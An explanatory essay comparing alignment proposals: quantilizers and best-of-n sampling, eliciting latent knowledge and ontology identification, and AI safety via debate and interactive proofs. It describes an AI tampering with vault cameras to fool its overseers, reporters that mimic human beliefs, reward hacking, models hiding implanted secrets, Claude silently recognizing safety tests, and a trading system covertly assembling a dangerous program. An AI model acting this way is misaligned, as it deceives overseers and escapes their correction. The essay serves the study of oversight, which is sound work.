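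Even a faithful model of human behavior may be a poor base distribution. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Trivial human choices might have huge good and bad consequences through long chains of cause and effect. These roughly cancel out because people cannot foresee them, but the expected harm alone could still be large, and the bound allows a quantilizer to multiply it by up to $1/q$. MIRI mentions a partial remedy called "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires the system to have a low impact only within a restricted domain.

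The other weakness is that the limit on a quantilizer's behavior loosens over repeated decisions. A quantilizer with $q=1/8$ can make an action up to 8 times as likely as its base distribution would. If it makes two decisions separately, it can make a particular pair of actions up to 64 times as likely, and after $n$ decisions the factor is $8^n$. This is a problem because harm can come from a combination of actions that are harmless individually. If the decisions are independent and their harms add up, the total expected harm is still at most 8 times what it would be under the base distribution.

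In one thought experiment, a trading system decides every minute whether to buy or sell a share, and its base distribution makes the two equally likely. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. With $q=1/2$, the system can choose either action every time, so it could write out a dangerous AI through trades that would each look normal on their own.

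Quantilizing the whole plan at once restores the bound of $1/q$ on everything the system does, but the few bits of choice then have to cover a million decisions instead of one, so the system can improve only slightly on its base distribution. An alternative is to assume more about the hidden cost. If each state of the world carries its own penalty, for instance, combinations of trades can do harm only through the states they lead to. A 2018 post by Vanessa Kosoy, indexed at GreaterWrong, extends quantilization to decision problems with many steps and finitely many states.

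### Best-of-n sampling

The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers are a kind of base distribution. Developers can therefore do something very like quantilization unintentionally. In best-of-$n$ sampling, they draw $n$ answers from a model, score each with a reward model (a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer), and return the highest-scoring one.

Best-of-$n$ can choose an answer only if it is among the $n$ draws, so the answer is at most $n$ times as likely to be chosen as it is to come up in a single draw. This is Taylor's bound with $n$ in place of $1/q$. Sriraman and Block (2026) use the bound in one of their proofs in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. In the example of the 1,000 actions, the catastrophic action always wins if it is drawn, so best-of-$n$ with $n=100$ chooses it about 9.5% of the time,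 compared with 10% for the 0.01-quantilizer.

Best-of-$n$ becomes more like a maximizer as $n$ grows. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. With more draws, the selected answer is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model overrates, so true quality can rise and then fall while the scores keep going up. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of methods including best-of-$n$, true quality has at most one such turning point, which makes it easier to find the right amount of selection.

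Sriraman and Block tried to remove the decline altogether. Their method maximizes the reward model's score, minus a penalty for giving any answer more than $M$ times its original probability. They proved that the best policy under this penalty is to sample at random from the top $1/M$ of the model's answers, which is a quantilizer with $q=1/M$. In practice, a developer can draw $N$ answers and return a random one from the best $N/M$. Drawing more answers locates the cutoff more precisely without changing the limit of $M$.

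Their guarantee concerns the win rate, which is how often a judge would prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary one from the same model. Taylor's bound instead covers any non-negative harm, including rare disasters that would barely affect a win rate. Ordinary best-of-$n$ already has a close to optimal win rate if $n$ is well chosen, so Sriraman and Block expect people to keep using it unless they need to be able to raise $n$ safely.

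Softer selection has had mixed results in robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. Here too, having more candidates led to choosing overrated ones. The researchers then fixed the number of candidates at 75 and chose among them at random, giving higher-scoring ones better odds. They tested this in 60 cases, each repeated ten times. No single degree of softness was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error, and they called the improvement modest.

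### Penalties for straying from a reference model

Developers also use a reference model during training. They reward the new model for high scores but subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its original probability. The best trade-off between score and penalty is reached by multiplying each answer's original probability by $e^{\lambda r}$ and rescaling the results to add up to one, where $r$ is the answer's score and a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty.

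*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) showed that maximizing the score with a KL penalty gives essentially the same distribution as best-of-$n$ if one first transforms the scores in a way that preserves their order. Without that transformation, a KL penalty protects less than a quantilizer does against a wildly wrong score. Suppose that $\lambda=1$ and that 999 of the 1,000 actions have the same score. If the catastrophic action scores 5 points more than the rest, its probability is about 13%, and if it scores 10 points more, its probability is 96%. The 0.01-quantilizer chooses it 10% of the time in both cases, because it uses only the ranking. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) similarly concludes that KL penalties in training do not solve the problem when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous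 errors are not rare enough to ignore.

The choice of base distribution causes trouble here too. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a KL penalty holds a model back if the reference model is poor, but relaxing the penalty lets the model exploit errors in the reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) finds that when the reference model imitates a trustworthy person, staying close to the imitation does not ensure staying close to the person. Quantilizers have the same problem, since their bound is also relative to the imitation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training methods omit the KL penalty, even though its purpose is to prevent reward hacking.

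Opinions differ on whether quantilizers are worth pursuing. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied a mathematical model in which an agent passes an idealized alignment test but may still be catastrophic once it optimizes hard enough. They take this as a reason to limit optimization, for example with quantilizers, instead of relying only on what happens before deployment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, credits Taylor with the intuition that a system has to optimize harder to find a way to game its reward than to find the behavior people want. But it concludes that weaker optimization would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts good plans along with bad ones. A contributor to Forethought's newsletter also wrote that how to train a quantilizer is an open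 problem.

Sampling avoids the training problem when $q$ is 0.01, since a few hundred draws are enough. It doesn't help when the task needs an idea that the base distribution would produce once in a billion draws. The system would have to draw about a billion candidates to find it, and at $q=10^{-9}$ the bound would allow a billion times the base distribution's expected harm.

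## Is eliciting latent knowledge the same problem as ontology identification?

Unlike the methods compared earlier, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and ontology identification are problems, and neither came with a solution. Here we have to ask whether their descriptions refer to the same difficulty.

In this literature, an ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its ontology. Suppose an agent models the world using classical physics, and its programmers tell it to keep a room at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that neatly corresponds to an atom, so its goal would no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc called this an ontological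 crisis.

One solution is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, since its sensors stay the same. De Blanc was dissatisfied with this because people want the agent to change the world, and any signal it receives is only a proxy that it may learn to manipulate. The alternative was to translate the goal into the new model. Let $O_0$ be the old model, $U$ the utility function that programmers defined on its states, and $O_1$ the new model. If a map $\phi$ turns each state of $O_1$ into a state of $O_0$ (or a probability distribution over several), the agent can value a new state by applying $U$ to its translation.

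To choose the map, de Blanc borrowed the idea of bisimulation from computer science, in which each of two models can simulate the other. We translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back with a second map, $\phi^{-1}$. The answer should match the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict the same observations. If $T^x$ gives a model's chances of moving between states after action $x$, and $A$ gives its chances of each observation in each state, the two maps should make

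$$\sum_x D\left(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\right)+D\left(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\right)$$

as small as possible, added to the same expression with the two models' roles exchanged. $D$ is the sum, over states, of the KL divergences between the true and the translated predictions.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believed it was in a corridor with four positions and wanted to stand at the right end. It could see only whether it was at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learned that the corridor had five positions. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched the new right end to the old one and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right end. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models, and hoped others would develop better ones.

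### Diamonds and ghosts

Researchers at MIRI, as de Blanc's institute was later called, kept returning to the problem. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to specify an agent that would use vast computing power to make as much diamond as possible. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, gives two reasons why it is not enough to define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. We may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, and even if we did, we might not know how to find diamonds inside the agent's model of the world.

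Suppose an agent learns by predicting what its webcam will show. Programmers can interpret those predictions, because they know what a webcam picture is, but they cannot interpret the rest of the model. If they ask for pictures of diamonds, the agent can take over the webcam and show itself pictures of diamonds.

Restricting the agent to models that the programmers understand also goes wrong. An agent that can only believe in classical atoms would explain quantum experiments by supposing that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's webcam. It would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside the computer. The commonsense response is to redefine carbon in terms of the new physics, which Arbital calls utility rebinding. According to the entry, nobody had even a candidate formula for this, but de Blanc's map is surely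 one, at least for small models.

John Wentworth approached the problem from the human side in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. If the pictures leave out a genocide, the ranking will ignore it, and the AI may learn that people only mind massacres they hear about. People care about the actual state of the world, including strangers whose happiness they will never observe, but they can only express what they care about in terms of their own models. Those models may be wrong; someone might value the happiness of ghosts, for example. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the unobserved variables in a person's model, if any do. Wentworth took the name from posts by Abram Demski but was not completely sure that Demski meant the same problem.

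### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) presented ELK in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault in three steps.

1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
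2. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and a second model learns to predict their judgments.
3. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage would get a good judgment.

Some of those actions may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. Extra cameras help, but a capable enough system could find plans that fool them all. The predictor must still have represented the tampering in some form to predict that the camera would keep showing a diamond after a theft. ELK is the problem of getting the predictor to report information it has represented in this way.

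The obvious method is to attach a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" We train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened, and hope it also answers honestly in hard cases.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. Both answer the easy cases perfectly, because people's beliefs about those cases are true. If people mislabel a case, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistake. But if the system fools the camera, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

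### Eight ways to fail

The report develops the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a plausible case where it would produce a bad reporter. One such case is enough to reject the strategy, even if it is unlikely. To keep the cases simple, the report mostly assumes that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which.

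| Strategy | How a bad reporter could still succeed in training |
|---|---|
| Have a person secretly tamper with the vault, then label the footage truthfully | It reasons like someone who has considered every trick a person could think of |
| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding before they label anything | The predictor may still know things that the assistants cannot affordably explain |
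| Have people adopt the most predictive model that machine learning can find | That model may contain nothing recognizable as a diamond |
| Penalize complicated reporters | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complicated than simulating a person |
| Penalize slow reporters | Simulating a person may be quick if the training questions are not hard enough |
| Penalize reliance on calculations the predictor makes late, such as the final footage | It may be possible to tell what people will believe before it is possible to tell what is true |
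| Penalize reporters that work with many different predictors | It checks for the predictor it expects and answers nonsense to any other |
| Penalize answers that are inconsistent across cases | It compares cases and adjusts its answers to look consistent |

The third strategy leads to the older problem. If the best available model doesn't represent diamonds in any familiar way, people who adopt it can no longer say where the diamond is, so they can't label the training data. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses "ontology identification" to mean finding the correspondence between such a model and the human one. The rest of its main argument is about this special case of ELK.

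The sixth is clearest in the case of a robber who first rigs the camera to show a diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter can predict that people will think the diamond is safe, even though the predictor has not yet computed whether the theft will happen. A reporter under pressure to answer early may learn to answer at that point, based on what people will think.

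Consistency checks are meant to catch subtler mistakes. Suppose an innocuous-looking action has a 49% chance of leading to tampering and a 1% chance of leading to a real defense of the diamond, so that the diamond looks safe about half the time. People who don't understand the action consider the two explanations equally likely. A human simulator would then report tampering in 25% of cases and a real defense in 25%, but both together in only about 0.5%, compared with about 6% if the two were independent. This pattern could expose the human simulator, but a more sophisticated bad reporter might learn to detect and correct such patterns.

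### De Blanc's map in the vault

Christiano and colleagues note that de Blanc's bisimulation objective fails in much the same way. They give the reason in a footnote, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose the human model has two states, one in which the diamond is safe and the camera shows it, and one in which the diamond is gone and the camera shows an empty pedestal. The AI's model has a third state, in which the diamond is gone but the camera shows a fake picture of it.

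The correct translation of the third state is "gone". But the human model then predicts an empty pedestal with certainty while the camera shows a diamond, so the KL divergence is infinite. Translating the third state as "safe" predicts the picture perfectly. If none of the states ever changes, the best map of this kind gives De Blanc's objective a total of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Minimizing the objective therefore selects the translation that counts a picture of a diamond as a diamond.

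De Blanc objected to goals defined by perceptions because the agent could manipulate what it perceives. But the map has to match the agent's observations, so the same manipulation is still possible. Giving the human model a third state for fake pictures would fix this example, but would not help with tampering that the programmers had never imagined. None of this refutes de Blanc, who did not claim to have a general solution.

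The objection that defeats the simplest ELK strategy also defeats the first published attempt at ontology identification that Christiano and colleagues know of. They describe an earlier discussion by Yudkowsky, "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger", as containing essentially the same counterexample. Yudkowsky mostly worried about mistakes in the training data, whereas they worry that simulating a person may be easier than translating, even with perfect data.

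### What ARC said it owed

Christiano and colleagues are unusually open about their precursors. In the ELK report's section on related work, they say they use "ontology identification" in roughly its earlier sense, and that readers who think ELK is important should give "significant epistemic credit" to the MIRI researchers who were interested in the problem long before them. They also call the pointers problem "essentially equivalent" to ontology identification. When ARC announced the report, it described the main contribution as presenting many possible approaches and discussing more precisely why the problem seems hard and important.

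Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered calling their report on eliciting latent knowledge "narrow ontology identification". After talking to other researchers, including some at MIRI, they decided that the differences in focus justified a new term, and they wanted one that was more evocative for people who think mainly about machine learning. They also found it hard to say exactly when a system has a model of the world that one could translate, so they preferred a broader problem that doesn't depend on this. They conceded that the older, narrower term might make for a more productive research focus.

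Eliciting latent knowledge mostly inherits its central problem from earlier work on ontology identification, though Christiano reached it by a different route. He had been considering what to do if training produced a capable agent with its own goals, and he wanted people to learn what such an agent knows instead of relying on it. Ontology identification was the obvious obstacle. We cannot count this as an independent rediscovery, because the older work was already circulating and he knew many of the people involved, but it is some evidence that the problem is hard to avoid.

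### Are the differences real?

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" claims three main differences from the older work. The first is that ELK is limited to narrow questions. Earlier writers often discussed borderline cases, such as whether a diamond maximizer should count carbon-14 as carbon, or whether people should value chimpanzees as persons. ELK requires a correct answer only in straightforward cases, such as when a thief has plainly taken the diamond. This makes the problem smaller and more tractable, but even this narrowing has a precedent. Arbital had suggested that a formal part of the problem might need to be separated from the reclassification of edge cases.

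The second difference is that ELK concerns a model trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors. De Blanc's programmers write the first ontology by hand and the agent later replaces it, whereas ELK's developers never understood the predictor's ontology. This is mainly a change of setting, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" itself calls it mostly a difference in framing. But it matters in practice, because developers can train a reporter, penalize it for being slow or complicated, and run experiments on existing systems, while nobody can experiment on a diamond maximizer with unlimited computing power.

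Third, ELK assumes less about what is inside the predictor. The predictor may not contain anything we would recognize as a world model, and it might even contain a process that learns or pursues goals. This makes ELK broader than ontology identification, and ELK's authors were unsure whether the older problem made up 5% or 50% of ELK's remaining difficulty. But Arbital had already described a predictor that simulates a universe, finds a superintelligent civilization inside it, and gets that civilization to do the predicting. Finding diamonds in such a predictor would take much more than translating one tidy model into another.

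ELK's problem is largely old, with minor changes. Neither ELK nor the earlier work on ontology identification had a mechanism that worked, but ELK's candidates are more varied than de Blanc's single map, and some of the proposed penalties seem to be new. ELK has no guarantee either, but it adds a demanding standard for one. An acceptable method must work however the predictor reasons and need only a little more computation than training the system without it. De Blanc set no such standard, and Yudkowsky's problem deliberately ignores how much computation a solution needs.

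The older paper has slightly better evidence, since de Blanc ran code on a model of a corridor, while the 2021 report relies on thought experiments. ELK is best described as a restatement of an old problem, together with a new research program for solving it.

### Reading out what language models know

People who train language models adopted the new vocabulary, as intended, and ARC encouraged this by offering a prize for solutions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the direct translator and the human simulator to frame the problem. It proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that the model will behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. *Split Personality Training* (2026) traces a line of research from ELK to Mallen and Belrose's 2024 work on "quirky" models. Simple probes of these models' activations (the numbers a network computes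 internally) recovered correct answers even when the models gave wrong ones.

*MechELK* (2026) credits Mallen and colleagues with formally introducing ELK, though Christiano, Cotra and Xu had named and defined the problem in 2021. Earlier work can be overlooked even when it uses the same name.

Other research tackles much the same problem without depending on ELK. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a user of a particular sex but, when asked, said it had no information about the user's sex. A second AI system tried to guess the secret using various methods. The most effective methods used only the model's inputs and outputs. Methods that examined the model's internals also helped consistently, but less. This is encouraging for people who audit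 models from outside, but a secret implanted by brief training may be easier to elicit than one a model acquired in some other way.

Researchers have also built something very close to ELK's reporter. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Training used about a million examples and, for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, took only 10 hours on a single high-end chip.

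According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can reconstruct the text that the model was reading and answer from that text alone, a shortcut called text inversion. This resembles ELK's human simulator, which also answers from what an outsider could see and ignores what the model has worked out for itself. The oracle may also answer from its own general knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites findings that such tools often do this, and that existing tests can be solved from the model's conversations without looking inside it.

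A better test is to hold the text fixed and change the secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different word without saying it. The versions processed identical text, but the same reading tool described their activations differently, which text inversion cannot explain. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares models like these with the originals they were trained from, and recovers the secret word for most of them.

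Both cases used a natural language autoencoder. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, one copy of a model describes an activation in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards them for an accurate reconstruction. This avoids the original flaw in ELK's simplest strategy, because it doesn't reward the reporter for agreeing with human judgments. But it has other flaws. For example, a description that merely repeats the text the model was reading could also allow a good reconstruction.

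Anthropic used the method to look for signs that its model Claude recognized safety tests without saying so. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions contained such signs 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The signs also appeared on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. We have no independent record of what Claude "thought", but the much lower rate in real conversations suggests that the descriptions reflect something real.

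In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation, so the correct answer was known. An auditor with these descriptions still failed in most attempts, but it identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other tools.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested for latent knowledge more directly. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With nearly all 32 phrasings of each question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. It had apparently picked up clues that it could not use when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so these facts were not very latent for that model.

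The descriptions also include false claims. To reduce them, Bazzani and Mossing added a final round of training in which another AI system rewarded claims it could confirm from the text and penalized those it could refute. This substantially improved accuracy on claims that could be checked this way, but when they applied the same rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The method is also close to ELK's original strategy of training on easy questions and hoping for honesty on the hard ones, and it leaves claims about the model's hidden reasoning unchecked.

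Most of these experiments look for something people already have a word for, such as a person's sex or a secret word, and the researchers can check the answer. In the hardest case of ELK, a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated pattern inside the model, and no one can confirm the translation between them. Christiano and colleagues thought it possible in 2021 that language models mostly use the same concepts as people, in which case this difficulty might rarely arise. They also thought it possible that models would become harder to understand as they surpassed human abilities. If so, a method could pass every test people can check and still give the wrong answer about the diamond.

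## How much of AI safety via debate comes from interactive proofs?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge, as a way to supervise AI on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Both systems see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that said the most useful true thing. Training rewards each system for winning, in a zero-sum game. After training, the systems can skip the argument and just give their opening answers, since the best opening should be an answer that survives attack.

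The proposal depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a system that plays well should tell the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie. They treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Courts rely on a similar hope, but the paper's main theoretical argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require.

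### One path through the tree

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them resigns because they no longer expect to change the judge's mind.

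The judge hears nothing about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because a debate follows only one path through the enormous tree of possible arguments and replies. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two Go professionals is evidence about which of them is better, even to an amateur who can't assess the moves.

For this to work, the debaters can't go back and change an earlier answer. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska. This rule makes sense at the end of training, when both debaters should already be using the best arguments they have, though it would be strange for people, who often learn something during an argument.

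### Turns of argument and classes of problems

To find out how much a debate could settle in principle, Irving and colleagues give the debaters unlimited computing power and replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

With no debaters, $H$ has to answer a question $q$ alone. The yes-or-no questions that algorithms of this kind can answer make up the class P. If Alice may make one statement $x$, she can supply a proof for $H$ to check, and the answer is yes if some proof passes:

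$$\exists x\; H(q,x)=1.$$

This is the class NP. If Bob may then reply with a statement $y$, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply:

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1.$$

For example, a judge who can only compare two itineraries at a time might have to decide whether the best of an astronomical number of itineraries includes Alaska. Alice names an itinerary that includes Alaska, and Bob wins if he can name a better one.

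Each further turn adds another "there is a move" or "for every reply" to the formula. The classes that need only a fixed number of turns make up the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues state as a theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. They summarize this as DEBATE = PSPACE.

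A machine with a polynomial amount of memory can run for an exponential number of steps, so no judge could read a full record of its work. But Alice can state what the machine's memory contains at the end and what it contained halfway through. If she is wrong about the end, at least one half contains an error, and Bob chooses which half to examine. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 30 rounds, a dispute over a billion steps has narrowed to a single step, which the judge can check. Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins any such debate by trying every possible line of argument, because it only has to remember one line at a time.

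### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting prime numbers. In a small version of this example, Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. Bob picks a half to challenge, and Alice divides her count for that half in the same way.

| Range | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice divides her claim | Half Bob challenges |
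|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 below 8, 3 from 8 up | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 below 12, 2 from 12 up | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 below 14, 1 from 14 up | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of numbers adds up to the claim above it, and then tests whether 15 is prime. 15 is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but Bob would have challenged the claim that included it. If she had told the truth from the start, she could have divided every total correctly, and Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

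There are about $10^{30}$ numbers of up to 100 bits, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly $10^{15}$ steps to count the primes among them. The debate needs only 100 rounds, some addition and one primality test. However, Bob has to do all the hard work, because he must know how many primes each half contains. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, but a real debater might know that Alice's total is wrong without knowing where the error is.

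### Alternation

Computer scientists had known this result for about forty years. In 1976 Ashok Chandra and Larry Stockmeyer, and separately Dexter Kozen, described a machine that alternates between two kinds of choice. At some steps the machine accepts if at least one continuation leads to acceptance, and at others only if all of them do. Their joint 1981 paper, *Alternation*, proves that an alternating machine running in polynomial time can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

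The two kinds of choice correspond to Alice's moves and Bob's. Drucker makes this correspondence explicit in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*. He defines a debate system as an interaction between two debaters with unlimited computing power, supervised by a verifier with limited power. One debater argues for yes and the other for no. His first theorem, which he credits to Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, is that polynomial-time debate systems can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. He credits the link between a fixed number of turns and the polynomial hierarchy to 1976 papers by Stockmeyer and Celia Wrathall.

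DEBATE = PSPACE is therefore a restatement in the strict sense, and even the word "debate" was already in use. Irving and colleagues do not present it as a discovery, and their two-sentence proof relies on a theorem from a textbook.

### Coin flips in place of an opponent

Interactive proofs are a different way for a weak verifier to use a powerful helper it doesn't trust. They have one prover and no opponent, and the verifier protects itself by asking unpredictable questions. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai independently presented a version of it at the same conference. Drucker describes an interactive proof as a debate in which one player makes completely random moves.

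The prime-counting game shows why random moves alone are not enough. Suppose there is no Bob, and the judge tosses a coin to decide which half of the range Alice must divide next. Alice's total of seven is false, so her count for one of the halves is false too, and the same happens each time she divides a range with a false count. To catch her, the judge has to pick the false half four times in a row, which has a 1 in 16 chance. For 100-bit numbers, the chance is about 1 in $10^{30}$.

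In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that interactive proofs can nonetheless handle everything in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. His proof, which built on work by Carsten Lund and others, turns the claim into algebra. Alice replaces her two numbers with a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 are her claims about the two halves. The judge then asks about its value at a random point in a finite field, a number system that wraps around like a clock. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so in a field of $p$ elements, a false polynomial has at most a $d/p$ chance of giving a true value at the point the judge picks. If $p$ is large, a lie almost always leads to another lie in the next round, until Alice has to make a claim that the judge can check directly.

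The proof that IP = PSPACE needs a formula for whatever the judge is checking, and human judgment doesn't have one, though primality does. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use the example of an AI system that drafts a contract. A lawyer can say whether a clause is acceptable, but nobody can evaluate the lawyer's opinion at a random point in a finite field. They note that, according to results from 1994, IP = PSPACE is false in general for computations that can consult a black box, which answers questions without revealing how. They replace the random questions with competing provers, which do work with a black box because a prover's opponent can lead the judge to a single question that the lawyer can answer.

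Irving (2019) had made a similar point in *Safety at OpenAI*, the slides for a talk. He noted that a single agent could reach PSPACE through IP = PSPACE, and that two could go beyond it through a related theorem. But he set these results aside because the proofs use "nasty finite field constructions". He argued that an AI system that has learned to play well on reasonable Go boards would play badly on boards the algebra had distorted.

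AI safety via debate takes little from interactive proofs in the narrow sense. It shares the weak verifier and the powerful, untrusted prover, but it uses an opponent in place of the random questioning that makes interactive proofs work.

### The busy voter

Setting two provers against each other was also an old idea. In 1988 Uriel Feige, Adi Shamir and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a weak verifier who consults an all-powerful oracle while an adversary tampers with some of the messages, which is much like listening to an honest adviser and a liar without knowing which is which. They showed that such a verifier can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

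The closest precursor to AI safety via debate is *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, by Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995). They imagine two election candidates who agree to a debate, and a voter who is too busy to catch more than a few bits of it. They show that if the candidates use the right format, the voter can sample a few random "sound bites" and work out with near certainty who won. They had presented the result at a conference in 1993.

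Two players with unlimited computing power take turns writing on a tape. Player 1 argues that the answer to a question is yes, and player 0 argues that it is no. The verifier tosses a number of coins proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the question, and uses them to decide which bits of the tape to read. It reads the same number of bits however long the debate is. If the answer is yes, player 1 can always make the verifier say so. If the answer is no, player 0 can keep the verifier's chance of being fooled below a fixed limit, and repetition can make that limit arbitrarily small. Condon and colleagues proved that the problems such a verifier can decide are exactly those in PSPACE, so it can decide every problem it could by reading the whole debate.

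A decisive lie could be a single word in a long transcript, so a verifier who reads only a few random bits would probably miss it. The players therefore write their moves in an error-correcting code, which spreads each move over a long string so that changing even a small part of the move changes a large fraction of the string. At the end, player 1 adds a proof that either a verifier who had read the whole debate would have declared player 1 the winner, or player 0 broke the rules of the code. The proof uses a format from the PCP theorem that lets the verifier detect a serious flaw by reading a few random bits.

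| | Condon and colleagues | Irving and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Two players with unlimited computing power | Two trained AI systems (with unlimited computing power in the theorem) |
| Sides | Fixed: one argues yes, the other no | Each debater chooses its answer, and they may agree |
| Judge | A polynomial-time algorithm that can toss coins | A person, or a model trained to predict the person (a polynomial-time algorithm in the theorem) |
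| What the judge reads | A few random bits | The whole debate |
| Who finds the flaw | The judge, by sampling | The opponent, by pointing to it |
| Language | An error-correcting code | Ordinary language |
| What it can decide | PSPACE | PSPACE, in the theorem |
| Purpose | To show that some problems are hard even to approximate | To train AI systems to give answers that people cannot check alone |

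Both papers address the judge's limited time. Condon and colleagues change the format so that the judge can skip most of the debate. Irving and colleagues keep debates short and would train a model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people have to judge only some of the debates. They also take a small step toward the busy voter by noticing that a judge need not take in a debate all at once. In theory, seeing a few consecutive statements at a time is enough, just as a novice can judge a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and then counting the score.

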